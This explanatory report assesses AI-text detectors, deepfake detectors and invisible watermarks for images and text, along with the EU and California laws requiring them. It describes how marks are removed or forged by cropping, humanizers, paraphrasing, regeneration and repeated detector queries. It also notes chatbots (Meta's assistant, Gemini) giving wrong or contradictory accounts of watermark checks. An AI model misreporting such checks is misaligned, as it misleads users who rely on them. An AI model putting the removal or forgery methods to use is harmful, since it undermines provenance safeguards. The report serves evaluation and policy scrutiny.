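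Karr and colleagues then tested the two products on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They had the model Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each abstract and write a new one from the article, then ran the AI versions through a "humanizer", a program sold to disguise AI text.

| What the detector judged | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
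| Original abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–25 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| The 2023–25 abstracts, rewritten by AI | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| New AI abstracts of the 2023–25 articles | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| All AI versions from 2023–25, after the humanizer | 3.4% | 3.9% |

In their appendix, Karr and colleagues call the flags on recent originals "inconsistent with sub-1% false-positive marketing". That claim is too strong because, as they acknowledge, some of the recent authors may have used AI. Only the 306 older originals are almost certainly human-written, and neither detector flagged any of them.

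Pangram flagged 26.6% of recent theology abstracts and 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts, but no older abstracts in either field. If the style of theology were enough to trigger the detector, Pangram should have flagged some of the older theology abstracts too. Theologians may now use AI more than chemists do, or their own prose may have come to resemble a chatbot's. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

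The clearer shortfall is in missed AI text. GPTZero missed about 15% of the entirely new AI abstracts, compared with the 0.4% implied by its advertised figure, and Pangram missed about 3%. These results cover short academic texts from one AI model, so they don't disprove the makers' benchmarks, but a university couldn't have predicted them from the advertisements.

The rewritten abstracts are harder to interpret. Karr and colleagues use them to represent AI help that many guidelines allow, and conclude that honest editing is more likely to be punished than disguised cheating. But they prompted the model to rewrite the abstract to "sound better and more human-like", which is more than correcting grammar. Flagging such a text can be correct under GPTZero's definition, but a university that allows AI polishing would still be flagging students who had followed its rules.

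### Why careful studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from testing different products. Park and colleagues got their worst results from open detectors, while Jabarian and Imas got their best from Pangram, a commercial one. None of these studies tested Turnitin, so Pangram's results cannot confirm or refute Turnitin's claims.

A single detector's accuracy can vary with genre and version. Originality.ai's false positive rate was at most 1% on longer passages in Jabarian and Imas's test and 3.8% in Epoch AI's, which used blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Pangram withstood the humanizer that Jabarian and Imas tried in 2025, but missed more than 96% of the AI abstracts that Karr and colleagues had put through a different humanizer. Claims that a detector withstands humanizers should therefore specify which humanizer was tested and when.

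A detector's accuracy in English can be irrelevant to its accuracy in another language. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested widely downloaded public detectors on Kazakh, and one of them flagged 81.4% of human passages as AI-written. It also tended to score human writing as more machine-like than AI writing, so changing its threshold could not have fixed it. Another detector, mDeBERTa, separated human from AI writing well but still flagged 7.6% of human passages at its default threshold. That problem is easier to fix if someone has enough local human writing to set a new threshold.

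False positive rates also depend on what a study counts. In the admissions study, each applicant submitted five essays, and GPTZero's false positive rate in 2022 was 0.3% per essay but 1.4% per applicant. Counting "Mixed" verdicts as AI raised Pangram's rate per applicant to between 6.3% and 11.9%, depending on the year.

### Deepfake detectors

In November 2022 Intel announced FakeCatcher, a deepfake video detector that it said was 96% accurate. The tool looks for slight colour changes in a face as blood flows beneath the skin. In July 2023 the BBC tested it on about a dozen clips of Donald Trump and Joe Biden. FakeCatcher caught all but one of the fakes but labelled several genuine clips as fake. It had particular trouble with pixelated video, where blood flow is harder to see. Ilke Demir, a researcher at Intel, replied that the system erred on the side of caution.

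A dozen clips are too few to disprove the 96% figure, but the BBC's test did show that the detector can mistake genuine footage for fake, a weakness that a single accuracy figure can hide. A news organisation that dismisses genuine footage as fake may do as much harm as one that broadcasts a fake.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) is a much larger test, with 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people shared on social media or submitted to a detection platform in 2024. It measures detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine item, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. A detector that was almost perfect on the older video tests would therefore be close to guessing on this one. Commercial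 detectors did better than open-source ones, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial system in one test reached 90% accuracy. It also cites a newer benchmark in which simple reductions in image quality defeated most open-source detectors. CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025) compares such results with the makers' advertising. For example, the detection company Hive says of the problem, "They said it couldn't be solved. We solved it".

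Some of the drop comes from how researchers set up the detectors. On the images in Deepfake-Eval-2024, the best commercial detector was 82% accurate, while three open models reached 61% to 69% after the testers trained them further on the new material. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, chose the training settings for one of those open methods more carefully and got 81%. Most of the gap between open and commercial image detectors therefore came from tuning. A detector with 81% accuracy is still far too inaccurate to rely on alone.

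### What a good detector can and cannot prove

The case for text detectors is stronger than the universities' announcements suggest, partly because the alternative is often a teacher's hunch. In the admissions study, five staff members judged essays that GPTZero had labelled as human or AI. Their AUC was 0.70, meaning that given a random essay with each label, they would rate the AI one as more suspicious about 70% of the time. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected. The admissions office used no detector, but applicants with AI-written essays were admitted less often than similar applicants without them. When a detector is switched off, people can still act on their suspicions, which have no published error rate.

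A detector with a false positive rate well under 1% is very useful for estimating how common AI writing is or choosing which essays to review more closely. That rate alone is not enough to justify accusing one person, because the chance that a flag is right also depends on how many students use AI. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* points out that a university has no way to measure that number.

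Detectors also check each student's work many times. A student who submits 40 papers during a degree, each with a 1% risk of a false flag, has a 33% chance of at least one if the errors are independent. At a 0.1% risk, the chance is about 4%. If the errors depend on a student's writing style instead, fewer students will be affected, but the same ones will be flagged repeatedly, so a second flag will add little evidence against them.

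Even when a detector correctly flags an essay, its score doesn't show whether the student had a chatbot write it or only improve its wording. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories, any AI use the student has disclosed and the student's explanation of the work, which can show how the essay was written.

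## Do invisible image watermarks survive editing as their makers said?

A watermark detector has an easier job than a deepfake detector, because it only looks for a signal that the company's own generator put in the picture, rather than inferring from the picture's appearance whether AI made it. These marks are almost perfectly readable in unedited files, and companies have said they also survive cropping, compression and screenshots. Google's own tests support that claim for its SynthID watermark, but a Reuters test contradicts it for Meta's Content Seal, at least when people crop away half or more of the picture.

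### How the mark gets in and out

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Google DeepMind built to mark all of Google's AI-generated images. The system adds the watermark to finished pictures, so it can work with any image generator. A neural network called the encoder changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, in a pattern that depends on the picture. A second network, the decoder, later scores a copy of the picture without using the original. If the score is above a set threshold, the copy counts as watermarked.

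The developers train the two networks together. They make a marked copy of an image, apply random edits to marked and unmarked versions, and penalise the decoder when it confuses them. In symbols, they look for the encoder *f* and decoder *g* that minimise the average of

loss(*g*(*τ*(*f*(*x*))), marked) + loss(*g*(*τ*(*x*)), unmarked), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*

Here *x* is the original image, *τ* is a random edit, and the loss is the penalty for a wrong answer. The function *d* measures how different the marked and unmarked versions look, and *ε* is the largest difference the developers will accept.

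The formula also shows why "robust" is an incomplete description of a watermark. Training prepares the decoder for the edits and strengths the developers chose. An edit they left out, or a much stronger version of one they included, may still destroy the signal. Gowal and colleagues complain that earlier research often overlooked simple changes such as small rotations and flips.

A mark can also carry a message, called the payload, which might identify the model or customer that produced the image. Developers then have to balance how easily the mark can be read, how visible it is and how long the payload is. A larger *ε* makes the mark easier to read but also easier to see, and a longer payload leaves less of the picture to carry each bit. In Google's tests, marks from an older system called StegaStamp survived added noise perfectly but left the most visible flaws. Nearly uniform images have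 little detail to hide a mark in, so developers can choose to leave them unmarked.

Reading a watermark's whole payload is harder than detecting the watermark. SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partners, carries 136 bits. After random edits, its decoder read 99.59% of the bits correctly. If the errors were independent, it would read all 136 correctly only about 57% of the time. The real figure is probably higher because errors are likely to cluster in badly damaged images. Developers can also add redundancy to correct some errors.

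### Meta's promise and the Reuters test

Meta launched its image generator, Muse Image, on 7 July 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) said the generator's pictures carry a hidden signal that "stays intact — even when cropped, compressed, resized, or screenshotted", but it gave no error rates and did not say how much cropping the signal could withstand. Meta also previewed a website where people could check an image for the mark. CoinGeek reported that Meta had made a similar promise about its older Imagine tool, saying that cropping, screenshots and changes of colour or brightness would not remove the watermark.

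Three days after the launch, Reuters published a test of Meta's AI image detector (Vyas and Davis, 2026, *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images*). The news agency generated 40 pictures with Muse Image and uploaded them to the detector, which verified all 40. Reuters then cropped the same pictures to between about a third and a half of their original size, and the detector failed to verify 22 of them (55%).

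Forty images are enough to show that the problem is common, but not to measure it precisely. With 22 misses in 40, the true miss rate for crops like these is plausibly between about 40% and 69% (95% confidence interval). The perfect score on the originals is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 9%. These ranges account only for chance. A different mix of subjects or crop sizes could change the result, and the article reports no test of smaller crops or real photographs.

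Meta replied that the tool was a preview, and that the watermark was designed to survive common edits but might be lost if someone cropped an image heavily. Calling the tool a preview is a weak defence, because in the launch post Meta used that word for the detector but made its promise about the watermark itself. The limit on cropping is reasonable, but Meta should have included it in the post.

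Meta's distinction between common edits and heavy crops leaves out crops that are both. If Reuters measured size by area, the range it tested includes or comes close to two ordinary crops. Cropping a widescreen 16:9 picture to a 4:5 portrait keeps 45% of it, and cropping it to fill an upright phone screen keeps about 32%. EBU Spotlight counts cropping among the most common changes to an image before someone reshares it.

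The promise held up better for screenshots. Engadget's *Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video* describes a short trial in which the detector found the watermark in new Muse Image pictures and in screenshots of them, but did not recognise pictures from earlier versions of Meta AI. Engadget also asked the assistant in Meta's app about a picture the detector had identified. The assistant answered that it had no tool for checking and that Meta AI did not automatically watermark images. The second claim was wrong for Muse Image.

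Neither trial can show whether cropping destroyed the signal or left it too faint for the current detector. Gowal and colleagues explain that a company can keep updating its decoder but cannot change the marks in images already in circulation. If enough of the signal is left, Meta could therefore recover some of the missed images by improving its detector. It could also lower the detector's threshold, but that would risk more false positives.

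### How SynthID performed under ordinary edits

Google's first public claims were more cautious. *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* (Gowal and Kohli, 2023) announced a beta version of SynthID on 29 August 2023 for a limited number of business customers using Google's Imagen model. PC Gamer's *Google begins trialling tool that adds a watermark to AI-generated images* quotes DeepMind's warning that the technology was not "foolproof against extreme image manipulation".

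The 2025 technical paper reported error rates. Gowal and colleagues marked 10,000 photographs with SynthID-O and seven other watermarks, then applied 30 common edits, such as compression, colour filters, cropping and added text. They set each detector's threshold so that its false positive rate, averaged over the harshest edits, was 0.1%. The table compares SynthID-O with two open-source systems from Meta.

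| Edits applied | SynthID-O | VideoSeal 1.0 (Meta) | WAM (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.98% | 100% |
| All 30, random strength | 99.98% | about 89% | 91% |
| Geometric edits, random strength | 99.98% | about 68% | 84% |
| Geometric edits, greatest strength | 99.97% | about 52% | 76% |
| Combined edits, greatest strength | 98% | about 31% | 56% |

VideoSeal averaged about 89%, but it had a serious weakness with geometric edits, after which it missed about a third of the marks. It found almost every mark after compression and similar losses of quality. A watermark promised to survive cropping, compression and screenshots could likewise survive some of them much better than others. However, the table has no results for Content Seal. The version in Muse Image is proprietary, and Meta offers its open-source watermarks separately.

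SynthID-O's results are excellent, but they come from its makers, who chose the edits and had trained their system to withstand similar ones. The developers of the rival systems had prepared for different sets of edits, and VideoSeal was mainly intended for video. The paper also tests the partner version on photographs, not the version Google used on its own AI images. An independent test with unfamiliar edits would be stronger evidence.

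In July 2026 a picture spread online that appeared to show the American senator Mitch McConnell in distress in a hospital bed. According to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID mark in the picture even though people had taken screenshots of it as it spread. This one case from real use shows that the mark can survive screenshots, but not how often it does.

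In Ali's test, OpenAI's checker, which also looks for SynthID, detected a watermark in only about 65% of the pictures, but some of those it missed may never have had one.

### When someone tries to remove the mark

Google's paper is much less ambitious about deliberate attempts to make a picture untraceable than about ordinary edits, such as cropping it to fit a phone screen. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they tried to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as possible. Their main aim was to stop people without access to the model's internals from removing watermarks on a large scale.

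Ars Technica reportedly found in July 2026 that SynthID survived ordinary edits but not regeneration by another AI model. This does not contradict the paper, because the paper's claim of resistance covers only weak regeneration models. But it means the 99.98% in the table does not show whether the mark would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

In April 2026 a software developer using the name Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered parts of SynthID. According to AI Directory, the developer said the method could weaken the mark in some images enough to interfere with detection, and could also add a mark to other images. Google disputed this and said the tool could not reliably remove SynthID. Both statements about removal may be true, since a tool can work on some images and still be unreliable. Settling the dispute would require an independent test that reports how many images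 lost their marks and how good they looked afterwards.

"A technology like this will always be attacked," Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind says in *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia*, a news report from May 2026.

Public detectors make watermarks harder to protect, because an attacker can use one to check whether an attempt to remove the watermark has worked. Gowal and colleagues mention limiting the number of queries as one defence. That may explain why Engadget reached a daily limit after checking a handful of images on Meta's site, though Engadget gives no reason for the limit. The limit also slows down honest outsiders who want to test the tool.

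### Marks on real pictures

An attacker might also forge a watermark instead of removing one. Putting a company's mark on a genuine photograph could make real evidence look fake, or make the company appear responsible for a picture its model never produced. In *A Content-dependent Watermark for Safeguarding Image Attribution*, Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2025) warn that current watermarks are vulnerable to forgery, which could damage AI developers' reputations and artists' rights.

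Google's system ties each mark to the content of its picture, so a mark copied from one image should not work on another. Gowal and colleagues also suggest that a company could store a compact numerical description of every image it generates, and accept a mark only if the picture matches a stored description. However, storing the descriptions costs money, and similarity searches produce more false matches as the collection grows.

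A detector can raise a false alarm even when nobody has forged a watermark. The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector* (2026) reports that Google opened its detector website to everyone on 7 October 2026, and that the site covers media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Two weeks later Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, though the people who had posted the images said this was wrong. Google updated the tool after the investigation, which suggests that at least part of the problem was on Google's side.

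Five images are too few to estimate a false positive rate. But OpenAI worried that even a low rate for its text watermark would produce many false flags if people checked enough files, and that concern applies here too. gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026) indicates how widely Google has applied the mark.

Some errors arise after the decoder has run. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Google's Gemini chatbot to check an image that the White House had posted. Gemini first answered that the picture contained signs of Google's AI, but its third answer was that Google's AI had not made it. In July, Schenk (2026) reported in *Warning* that Gemini gave contradictory results for the same video file and appeared to mix up results within a chat. A chatbot can misreport a check even if the watermark is intact, so these cases are weak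 evidence about the watermark itself.

Even a correct positive result can mislead, because Google's mark does not show whether AI generated the whole image or only edited it, as Full Fact notes in *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*. The same is true of a positive result from OpenAI's checker. A newspaper that treated every mark as proof of fabrication could reject a genuine news photograph because its owner had used AI to tidy the background. Some AI edits may also be too small for SynthID to label and detect, such as a change to the colour of a small flower, according to Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025).

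### Is catching some fakes better than catching none?

Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Reuters that watermarks, like other security measures, can be useful without being watertight, and that catching only 90% of cases would still be a great leap from zero. The Next Web's *Meta's AI detector can't catch its own cropped fakes* objects that a detector with a 55% miss rate falls far short of 90%. But catching 45% is still better than catching none, so the objection doesn't defeat her argument.

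The more serious worry is that people will read a missing mark as proof that a picture is real. Suppose everyone who sees a fake checks it first. Let *q* be the share who would have believed it without the detector, *q*′ the share who believe it after a clean result, and *m* the miss rate. The detector reduces the number of people fooled as long as

*m* × *q*′ < *q*

If 30% of people would believe the fakes without a detector, then at Reuters' miss rate of 55%, the detector would do more harm than good only if more than about 55% of people believed a fake after seeing a clean result. At a miss rate of 10%, it could not do net harm. So Barrington is probably right about marked images that people share carelessly.

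Her argument is much weaker for people who intend to deceive. They can choose a generator that adds no mark, or try to remove the mark. For their pictures *m* may be close to 1, in which case almost any extra trust in a clean result leaves more people fooled. As AIhub (2025) points out, only Google's products and a few others add SynthID, so a clean result can't rule out the many generators that don't use it.

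Meta's description of a negative result is misleading. Its FAQ, as quoted by Engadget, says that a negative result means it is "unlikely" that someone processed the image with the Meta AI app or website. That would usually be true even without the detector, because most pictures online don't come from Meta AI. If Reuters' miss rate applies and the detector makes no false positives, someone who was 80% sure that a heavily cropped picture came from Muse Image should still be about 69% sure after a negative result. For pictures from Meta's older models, which the detector did not recognise in Engadget's trial, a negative result is no evidence either way.

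When OpenAI's checker finds nothing, the company calls the result inconclusive, which is more accurate than Meta's wording. If Meta adopted the same wording, its detector would be much less likely to give false reassurance, even without a better watermark.

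## Can outsiders check the marks that laws now require?

Since August 2026, laws in the European Union and California have required AI companies to put detectable marks in what their systems generate. Outsiders can test those marks only if they can use the matching detector. When the rules took effect, several large companies seemed to have no public detector of their own. In late November, most people still could not check text for Claude's watermark.

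### What the laws require

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-made. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The article doesn't specify how much editing a mark must survive. The European Commission (2026) said in its 20 July guidelines that a mark without an available detector doesn't comply. The guidelines also exempt source code and very short outputs.

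The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, turns the article into specific commitments. Signing is voluntary and is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law. Signatories generally have to put both signed metadata and a hidden watermark in images, audio and video. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens.

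Signatories must also offer a free detector, and must let the public use it if the public may see the content. But because watermarks in plain text are less reliable, a company may restrict its plain-text detector to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, until better methods exist. A company that retires a detector must replace it with one that works at least as well and can still read the old marks. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* puts the maximum fine for breaking the marking rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

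California's law covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Under the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), which amended and delayed an earlier act, providers must offer a free tool that shows whether their system created or altered an image, video or audio clip. The tool does not have to cover text. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, quote the law's requirement that disclosures be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove".

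The EU rules have two start dates because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave extra time to providers of systems already on the market.

| Who must comply | Start date |
|---|---|
| Providers of AI systems that entered the EU market on or after 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of AI systems already on the EU market before then | 2 December 2026 |
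| Large providers of image, video or audio generators in California | 2 August 2026 |

The California date comes from Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The title of the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* puts it a day earlier.

### Thirteen companies and six detectors

In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for the detectors that companies were supposed to provide. They examined 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and TikTok, and ran 243 tests. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that identified every image from its own company's AI tool.

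Indicator said the seven missing detectors seemed to breach current legal obligations. The claim is more convincing for California than for the EU. Indicator chose companies whose estimated traffic exceeded California's threshold, and the state's law applied to them immediately. In the EU, a company whose system was already on the market had until December. Signatories of the EU code may also rely on a shared or third-party detector, so the lack of a dedicated one would not necessarily break the code. About 190 organisations signed some part of the code, but Indicator counted only 82 that had signed the part on marking and detection.

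The finding about the six detectors shows that imperfect detection was common, but not how serious it was, because a detector failed this standard whether it missed one image or most of them. The result also depends on which images the testers use, as Reuters showed by cropping the pictures it gave to Meta's detector.

The audit left out Anthropic because its Claude models do not generate photorealistic images or video. Anthropic's best-known mark is in Claude's text.

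### How a secret key marks text

The simplest text watermarks make a model more likely to choose its next word from a favoured half of the possible words. A secret key and the preceding words determine which half is favoured. The detector counts the favoured words among those the model was free to choose.

Suppose a text contains 200 such free choices. If it has no watermark, each choice has a 50% chance of being a favoured word, so the expected count is 100. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically varies by chance, is √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. For *n* free choices, the detector can calculate

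*z* = (favoured words − *n*/2) / (√*n*/2)

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of favoured words exceeds what chance predicts. Suppose the watermark raises the count to 130 out of 200 chosen words, and someone replaces half of those words without knowing the key. The 100 remaining words include about 65 favoured ones, and the 100 new words include about 50 by chance, so the count falls to about 115.

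| Text | Favoured words out of 200 | *z* | Chance that unmarked text scores at least this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark, typical result | 100 | 0 | about 1 in 2 |
| Watermarked, unedited | 130 | 4.2 | about 1 in 75,000 |
| Watermarked, half the words replaced | 115 | 2.1 | about 1 in 50 |

A count of 130 is strong evidence of the watermark, but 115 is weak evidence, because about 200 in every 10,000 unmarked texts of this length would reach it by chance. A detector with a false positive rate of about 1% would need a threshold of 117, so it would narrowly miss the rewritten text. Real edits can weaken the evidence more than this calculation suggests, because a new word can also change which words the key favours next.

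Shortening the text also weakens the evidence. If 65% of the words are favoured, *z* is 4.2 for 200 choices but only 2.1 for 50, the same as for the rewritten text. A factual or formulaic passage may contain far fewer free choices than words, so it has to be longer to provide the same evidence.

### How SynthID-Text differs

The watermark in Claude's text comes from SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024 and was already using in its Gemini chatbot. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains how it differs from the simple scheme, which raises the scores of half the vocabulary. SynthID-Text instead draws several candidate words from the model's own probabilities, uses the key and the preceding words to give each candidate a number, and picks one through a knockout tournament that favours higher numbers. The detector recalculates the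 numbers for the words in a text and checks whether their average is unusually high.

Suppose a tournament draws two candidates from a model that is equally likely to write "overcast" or "grey", and the key gives "overcast" the higher number. "Overcast" wins whenever it is drawn at least once, which happens 75% of the time. A key that gave "grey" the higher number would have the opposite effect, so the two words remain equally likely on average across keys, as they do with OpenAI's textGrain. If one word had a probability of 99%, both draws would produce it about 98% of the time, and the key would rarely affect the result.

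In this "non-distortionary" setting, the watermark does not change how likely any single response is. But if the key stays fixed, repeated answers to one prompt can become more alike. Google's method also has a setting that gives a stronger signal but changes the probabilities. Anthropic has not disclosed which setting Claude uses or how strong the signal is.

### What Anthropic promised for Claude

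Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works*, published on 14 August 2026, described the watermark as a way to comply with EU law and said the company would apply it worldwide. Anthropic wrote that the watermark had no practical effect on quality, added no hidden characters and carried no information about the user. Some users cancelled their subscriptions in protest. According to Nemecek and colleagues, a tool advertised as removing the watermark gained more than 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*, points out that Google had used the same technology since 2024 with almost no controversy.

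Anthropic disclosed its watermark's limits. It works poorly on short or factual passages, and on text that Claude has only proofread. Code generally carries less of it than prose. Light editing probably won't remove the mark completely, but a complete rewrite will. A positive result does not show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, and a negative result does not show that a person wrote it. A translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the original.

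These limits are more specific than Meta's promise that its image mark would survive cropping. But Anthropic gave no error rates, so readers can't tell how much text counts as "short" or how many changes count as "light editing".

In August, Anthropic said it would "soon" offer a way for others to check text for the watermark. A detector was in private preview by 10 November, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Regulators, law enforcement, news organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups could apply to use it, as could businesses that needed it to comply with the law. Anthropic planned to widen access over time. Its free checker is open to everyone but reads only the signed metadata attached to files. On 20 November, *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026)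 reported that most people still could not test text for the watermark.

So Anthropic had partly delivered the promised detector, and the EU code permits the restriction. Anthropic has also been adding the watermark to models released before August. It later updated its help page to include more of these models, going back to Claude Opus 3, but warned that several may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. For those models, failing to find a watermark is therefore even weaker evidence that Claude was not involved.

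### What outsiders can and cannot test

Without the key, an outsider can't calculate a text's watermark score. Testing whether the mark survives light editing requires marked text, edited copies and a detector. If the company's detector gives only a yes-or-no answer, testers can count how often edits remove the mark, but they can't see how close the mark came to being lost in the other copies. Nemecek and colleagues therefore ask companies to release a detector that reports scores, along with pairs of outputs made with and without the watermark.

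Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's claims without a detector. Anyone can inspect Claude's text for hidden characters and check how many tokens it uses, and Nemecek and colleagues report that users' inspections agreed with the company. But no test of the outputs could confirm the claim that nobody can trace a text to a particular user. A company could give every customer a different key and identify the source of a text by finding the key that matches. The published method does not do this, but an independent auditor would have to examine how Anthropic assigns its keys to confirm that the company doesn't either.

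Outsiders can also test the open-source version of SynthID-Text, as Nemecek and colleagues did on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model 500 prompts and compared responses with and without the watermark. They also compared two unwatermarked responses to measure how much the text varied by chance. The watermark changed average perplexity by 0.3%, no more than chance could explain. An AI judge comparing pairs of answers preferred the watermarked ones 50.1% of the time for Gemma and 51.5% for Llama, counting ties as half. On 364 programming problems, Gemma's code passed its tests about equally often with and without the watermark, while Llama's pass rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7% with it.

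These results support Anthropic's claim about quality, at least for prose, but are less encouraging about detection. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector found 39% of watermarked prose passages of 200 tokens, and 56% to 59% of those of 400 tokens. If someone checked 1,000 passages of 200 tokens, 100 of them watermarked, the detector would find 39 of the watermarked passages and wrongly flag 9 of the others. About 81% of its flags would be correct, but it would miss 61 watermarked passages. The EU code requires watermarks on text just over 200 tokens long.

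Watermark detection on code was close to guessing, with an AUC of 0.55 for Gemma and 0.57 for Llama. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. The Commission's guidelines exempt source code, so poor detection on code would not by itself breach Article 50(2), although Nemecek and colleagues treat it as a problem for companies that must make their output detectable.

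Claude may do better or worse than these models. Its settings could be stronger, and Google's open-source release includes a trained detector that Nemecek and colleagues did not use. Their figures cover one setup, and independent researchers with access to Anthropic's preview could test Claude's version.

### Would a watermark stand up in court?

In a July 2026 study, Tamim and Khan asked whether text watermarks were reliable enough to serve as evidence in court. They tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text and two methods that count favoured words, KGW and Unigram. KGW changes its list of favoured words with the preceding word, while Unigram uses the same list throughout. For each method, they generated 30 watermarked texts from 15 prompts, then had a language model reword them repeatedly. They kept 846 rewrites that stayed close in meaning to the originals but differed enough in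 wording.

| Method | Watermarked texts missed before rewriting | Rewrites of detected texts that lost the mark | Human-written controls wrongly flagged, after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 21 of 30 (70%) | 100 of 100 | 0 of 237 |
| Unigram | 25 of 30 (83%) | 41 of 41 | 0 of 237 |
| SynthID-Text, open-source version | 24 of 30 (80%) | 58 of 59 (98.3%) | 10 of 184 (5.4%) |

The miss rates before rewriting were very high, but the texts were only 50 tokens long, a quarter of the length at which the EU code requires a watermark. Tamim and Khan also set a strict threshold of *z* = 4 for the two methods that count favoured words. If a key favours half of the vocabulary, a text with 50 free choices needs 40 favoured words (80%) to reach that threshold, while a text with 200 free choices needs about 65%. A detector would therefore be expected to miss most 50-token texts with a moderate watermark.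 Tamim and Khan acknowledge that longer texts need testing.

The rewriting results also come from fewer texts than the table may suggest. The 100 KGW rewrites came from nine texts that the detector had recognised before rewriting, and the 59 SynthID-Text rewrites came from six. Still, other research also finds that rewording weakens text watermarks. Tamim and Khan cite WaterPark, a larger benchmark from 2025, in which SynthID-Text's true positive rate fell from 99.8% on unedited text to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation. The rate on unedited text was much higher than in Tamim and Khan's own tests, but the decline was similar.

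In their courtroom argument, a prosecutor presents a positive watermark result, then the defence rewords the text and the detector no longer finds the mark. That would show that a negative result is poor evidence that a text is human-written, but it would not show that the prosecutor's positive result was wrong. To judge that, the court would need to know how often the detector flags unmarked text. The 5.4% rate for SynthID-Text would be a serious problem in a trial, but it comes from 184 reworded controls and one configuration, so it can't be taken as the error rate of Google's or Anthropic's own system.

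Tamim and Khan also applied the Daubert criteria, which American federal courts use to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. They judged that all three methods met two of the five criteria, testability and peer review, but lacked a stable error rate and established forensic standards. Those two failures are the most persuasive part of their case, because a company can change its threshold or model without telling the court. Their own scorecard was less useful, since Unigram reached exactly the 40 points out of 60 needed for a "conditionally ready" rating even though it had missed 83% of unedited texts. They present this result as a warning about scorecards.

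Proving a case in court also demands more of the marks than the law that requires them. According to the Commission's guidelines, Article 50(2) is meant to help people recognise AI content and verify its origin.

### Marks that survive editing are easier to misuse

*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, reviewed five ways of identifying AI text: watermarks, marks built into a model's weights or structure, metadata, stored logs of what a system has generated, and detectors that look for machine-like writing. It compared them with five requirements drawn from the wording of Article 50: effectiveness, robustness, reliability, accessibility and interoperability. The study found that the methods came close to meeting most of these requirements individually, but no method met them all.

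Robustness and reliability conflict because Puccetti's definition of reliability includes being hard to forge. If a watermark survives substantial editing, someone can turn a harmless answer into something malicious and leave the company's mark in place. The detector would correctly find the mark, but readers might blame the company for words its model never wrote. Signed metadata is much harder to forge, but anyone can remove it by copying the text into another document. Using both does not completely solve the problem, because a forger can discard the metadata and edit the watermarked text. A law that requires both robustness and reliability "as far as this is technically feasible" therefore leaves companies and regulators to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

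One reason to keep the keys secret is that someone with the key to a simple watermark could forge it by writing a text full of favoured words, making the text look like the model's work. Access to the detector alone is less dangerous, though it helps people trying to remove the mark, as it does with images. The EU code also raises the concern that an uncertain result could mislead the public. Some newer schemes let anyone check a mark with a public key that can't be used to forge it, according to Nemecek and colleagues, so secrecy can be avoided.

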